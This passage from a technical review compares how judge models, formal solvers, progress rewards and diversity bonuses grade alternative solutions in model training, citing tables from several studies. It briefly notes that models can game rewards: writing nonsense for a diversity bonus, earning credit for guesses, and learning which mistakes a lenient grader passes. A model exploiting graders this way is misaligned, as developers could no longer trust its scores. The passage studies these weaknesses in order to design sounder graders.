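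The human strategies that Yang and colleagues collected would make a good test of whether a judge can credit valid alternatives. Researchers could use one strategy for each of the 80 problems as the reference and have the judge grade the other 137, counting every rejection as a mistake. They could then plant an error in each of those 137 and count how many the judge still accepts.

### Does seeing the reference make a judge stricter?

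*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how a reference affects a judge. Its benchmark contains 489 real software tasks, and a judge model scores each submission by reading the code and running tests. The judge graded thousands of submissions twice, once with the official fix in view and once without it.

| Task | Mistake | With official fix | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
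| Fixing code | Rejects a correct submission | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixing code | Accepts an incorrect submission | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| Writing tests | Rejects a correct submission | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Writing tests | Accepts an incorrect submission | 35.2% | 34.9% |

For code, the official fix seems to have kept the judge from accepting many incorrect submissions, while leading it to reject almost no additional correct ones. Guan and colleagues conclude that it makes the judge more precise without making it more rigid. But the table uses the benchmark's automatic test script to decide which submissions are correct, and the paper shows that this script rejects valid alternatives. In one task, for the database program Valkey, the official fix changed a table of commands, while the model's code checked which command was running. The model's code worked, but the script gave it no credit.

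When the script fails a valid alternative and the judge passes it, the pass appears in the table as a wrongful acceptance. If the judge instead rejects it for differing from the official fix, the number of wrongful acceptances falls. Some of the drop from 14.3% to 8.7% could therefore come from the judge rejecting valid alternatives.

The researchers also sorted submissions by the score the judge gave when it could see the fix. The highest-scoring submissions got slightly lower scores when the judge couldn't see it, which the researchers take as evidence that showing the fix doesn't hurt correct alternatives. This evidence is inconclusive, because any alternative the judge had marked down for differing from the fix would not be in the top group.

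The wording of the criteria is another reason to doubt that the judge credits valid alternatives. For tasks in which a model also sets up the software and writes the tests, the judge awards full marks for code quality only if the code is "highly aligned with gold direction", meaning close to the official fix. In these tasks, scores for code were 18.4 points higher when the judge couldn't see the official fix. In tasks that only required a fix, the criteria lacked this phrase and the gap was 4.4 points. The phrase may account for part of the larger gap, since a judge can't apply it without seeing the official fix, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

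In 93 disagreements between the judge and the script over code fixes, human reviewers sided with the judge 94.6% of the time. They had read the judge's reasoning first, which may have influenced them, but the margin is large enough that a judge with a reference is very probably fairer than a rigid script. We don't yet know whether it is fairer to alternatives than a judge without a reference.

### Checking steps by logic or by progress

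A formal checker can check reasoning without a stored solution. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, trained models on logic puzzles using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together. The model translates the clues into formal statements and writes each step in words and in formal notation. A step is valid if it is consistent with the clues and its negation is not. It is also novel if it doesn't restate a clue and doesn't already follow from earlier steps and the basic rules of the puzzle.

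Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each own a different pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. Ben owns the cat, and Ann doesn't own the dog. A student can first work out that Ann owns the fish and then that Cara owns the dog, or the other way round. The solver accepts both steps as valid and novel in either order. *StructReward* requires matches to follow the order of the reference, so a student who took the steps in the opposite order would match only one of them.

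The reward combines several scores:

> reward = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × (0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction)

The base gives up to 0.60 for the right answer and up to 0.25 for usable formatting. Consistency measures whether the steps fit the final answer. Good steps can add as much as 0.70 if the answer is right and 0.35 if it is wrong. The table shows the share of logic-grid puzzles that models solved after training.

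| Model | Outcome reward (better of two versions) | Solver-based reward | Solver-based reward without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 54.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 77.9% | 69.4% |

Without the novelty score, three of the four models did worse than with an outcome reward. Penalising contradictions was evidently not enough, and the reward also had to encourage progress. Ali and colleagues didn't measure whether their models used more varied routes.

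The solver accepts any statement that follows from the clues, however many steps it skips. In the rectangle problem, it would accept *A* ≤ 25 as a first step, because this follows from *l* + *w* = 10. A model that had guessed the result would get the same credit for that line as one that had derived it. Formal checking can also favour some methods over others. A solver that handles equations and inequalities could check every line of the solution with *t*, but it couldn't check *A*′ = 10 − 2*l* in the calculus solution without a definition of the derivative.

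The novelty score serves a similar purpose to the progress reward that Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024, which measures how much a step raises the chance of a right answer. A progress reward works for problems that nobody can formalise, but it can penalise a correct step if the model that finishes the solutions can't make use of it. If that model succeeds in 6 of 8 continuations from the start but only 3 of 8 after *A* = 25 − *t*², the step scores 0.375 − 0.75 = −0.375. This weakness may partly explain the low figures for continuations in Rizvi and colleagues' comparison, where the method recognised only about half of the correct steps that combined several others.

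### Bonuses for unusual solutions

The remedies so far try to stop graders from penalising alternatives. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, instead reward solutions for being different. A solution gets a bonus if it is unlike the others in its group, but only if its final answer is right. Without that condition, a model could earn the bonus by writing nonsense. One version of the bonus measures differences in wording, and the other looks at formulas:

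> formula diversity = formulas that appear in no other solution of the group / all formulas in the solution

If seven of eight correct solutions use calculus in identical notation and the eighth uses *t*, four of the five results in the eighth are unique, so its formula diversity is 0.8. The other seven have a formula diversity of 0. Since all eight answers are right, only this difference affects the advantages, which are +2.65 for the solution with *t* and −0.38 for each calculus solution. These are the same size as the advantages in a group where a grader marks down the only solution with *t*, but opposite in sign. Again, the size of the bonus doesn't change the advantages.

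The bonus disappears when two solutions in the group use *t* in the same notation, because neither then contains a unique formula. It also rewards superficial differences. A calculus solution that calls the length *x* instead of *l* also gets 0.8. The unexplained guess "20 divided by 4 is 5, and 5 times 5 is 25" gets a bonus of 1.0, more than the proof, if no other solution contains those two calculations.

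Hu and colleagues report gains of 3.2 points over an outcome reward on tests outside mathematics and 6.7 points in pass@32 on AIME 2025. They also present a proof that their diversity bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best. That guarantee seems too strong, because the total bonus equals the diversity of the finished solution. If two models always answer correctly, the one with more varied solutions receives a higher reward.

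The results suggest that the bonus helps models find more answers, but not that it leads them to use more methods. Lee and colleagues found that common measures of wording are poor at detecting differences in approach. A judge model that grouped solutions by approach would be a better basis for the bonus, though it would take more compute.

### What a lenient grader lets through

The easiest way to avoid rejecting valid alternatives is to accept nearly everything. Rizvi and colleagues trained two reward models on *SPARE*'s labels and tested them on ProcessBench, the mistake-finding test that Fan and colleagues also used. The table shows the results for one set of competition problems.

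| Labels used for training | Size of reward model | Correct solutions accepted | First mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SPARE* | 8 billion parameters | 91.6% | 6.1% |
| *SPARE* | 3 billion parameters | 89.2% | 16.0% |
| Human | 7 billion parameters | 90.1% | 48.0% |

The first model looks best if we count only accepted solutions, but it found hardly any mistakes. The model trained on human labels accepted about as many correct solutions and found far more mistakes, so a grader can be generous towards correct work without being less accurate. However, the model trained on human labels also had about six times as much training data and a different starting model, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

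Strictness and leniency also do different kinds of damage in training. Suppose five of eight solutions use calculus correctly, one uses *t* correctly and two contain a plausible mistake. If the grader gives each solution 1 or 0, the advantages are:

| Grader | Calculus | With *t* | Faulty solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 each |
| Also rejects *t* | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 each |
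| Accepts one faulty solution | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict grader treats the proof with *t* like a mistake. The model learns nothing from a grader that accepts everything, which wastes the group but doesn't train the model to stop using any method. A grader that accepts only some mistakes can be worse than one that accepts everything, because the model learns which mistakes pass.

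Checking the final answer limits the damage a lenient judge can do. If a step score counts only when the answer is right, as in *StructReward*, the judge can let through bad reasoning but not wrong answers. The student whose two errors cancelled out would still get credit, but most faulty solutions would not. A developer can therefore use a lenient judge for problems with checkable answers. Proofs without a final answer need a stricter judge, or a formal checker that verifies that each line follows from the ones before it.

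### Which remedy suits which task

The costs differ as much as the methods.

| Task | Suitable remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems with a few well-known methods | Several references | Experts must write and check each one |
| Maths with checkable answers | Judge with a verified reference | A teacher solution for each problem and a judgement for each attempt |
| Software | Judge that reads and runs the code | About three to four minutes for each code fix |
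| Logic puzzles and formal proofs | Formal checker | Translating the problem and every step |
| Long problems that are hard to formalise | Progress reward | Many extra attempts to finish each solution |
| Problems with checkable answers where variety matters | Bonus for unusual correct solutions | Little computing, but some rewards for mere rewording |

Progress rewards can take a lot of computation. If eight solutions have five steps each, and the model makes eight continuations from each of the four intermediate points, one problem takes 256 extra attempts. Rizvi and colleagues' judge used an average of 4,591 tokens (pieces of text) to label a solution, compared with 10,569 for sampled continuations. Running a solver takes little computation by comparison. Ali and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on four GPUs in about 45 minutes per pass through the data.

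Developers can also combine remedies, as SQA combines its two schemes. A program would first compare each solution with the stored references and give full credit for a complete match. It would send only solutions with the right answer but unmatched steps to a judge, which could restore the missing credit. In the group with five calculus solutions, two with *t* and one wrong answer, the judge would read two solutions instead of eight. This saves the most judging when a model mostly uses the expected method, which is also when reference matching does the most to eliminate alternatives. The combined approach would not catch a guess like "5 times 5 is 25", whose results all match, unless the program also required the key steps of at least one reference.
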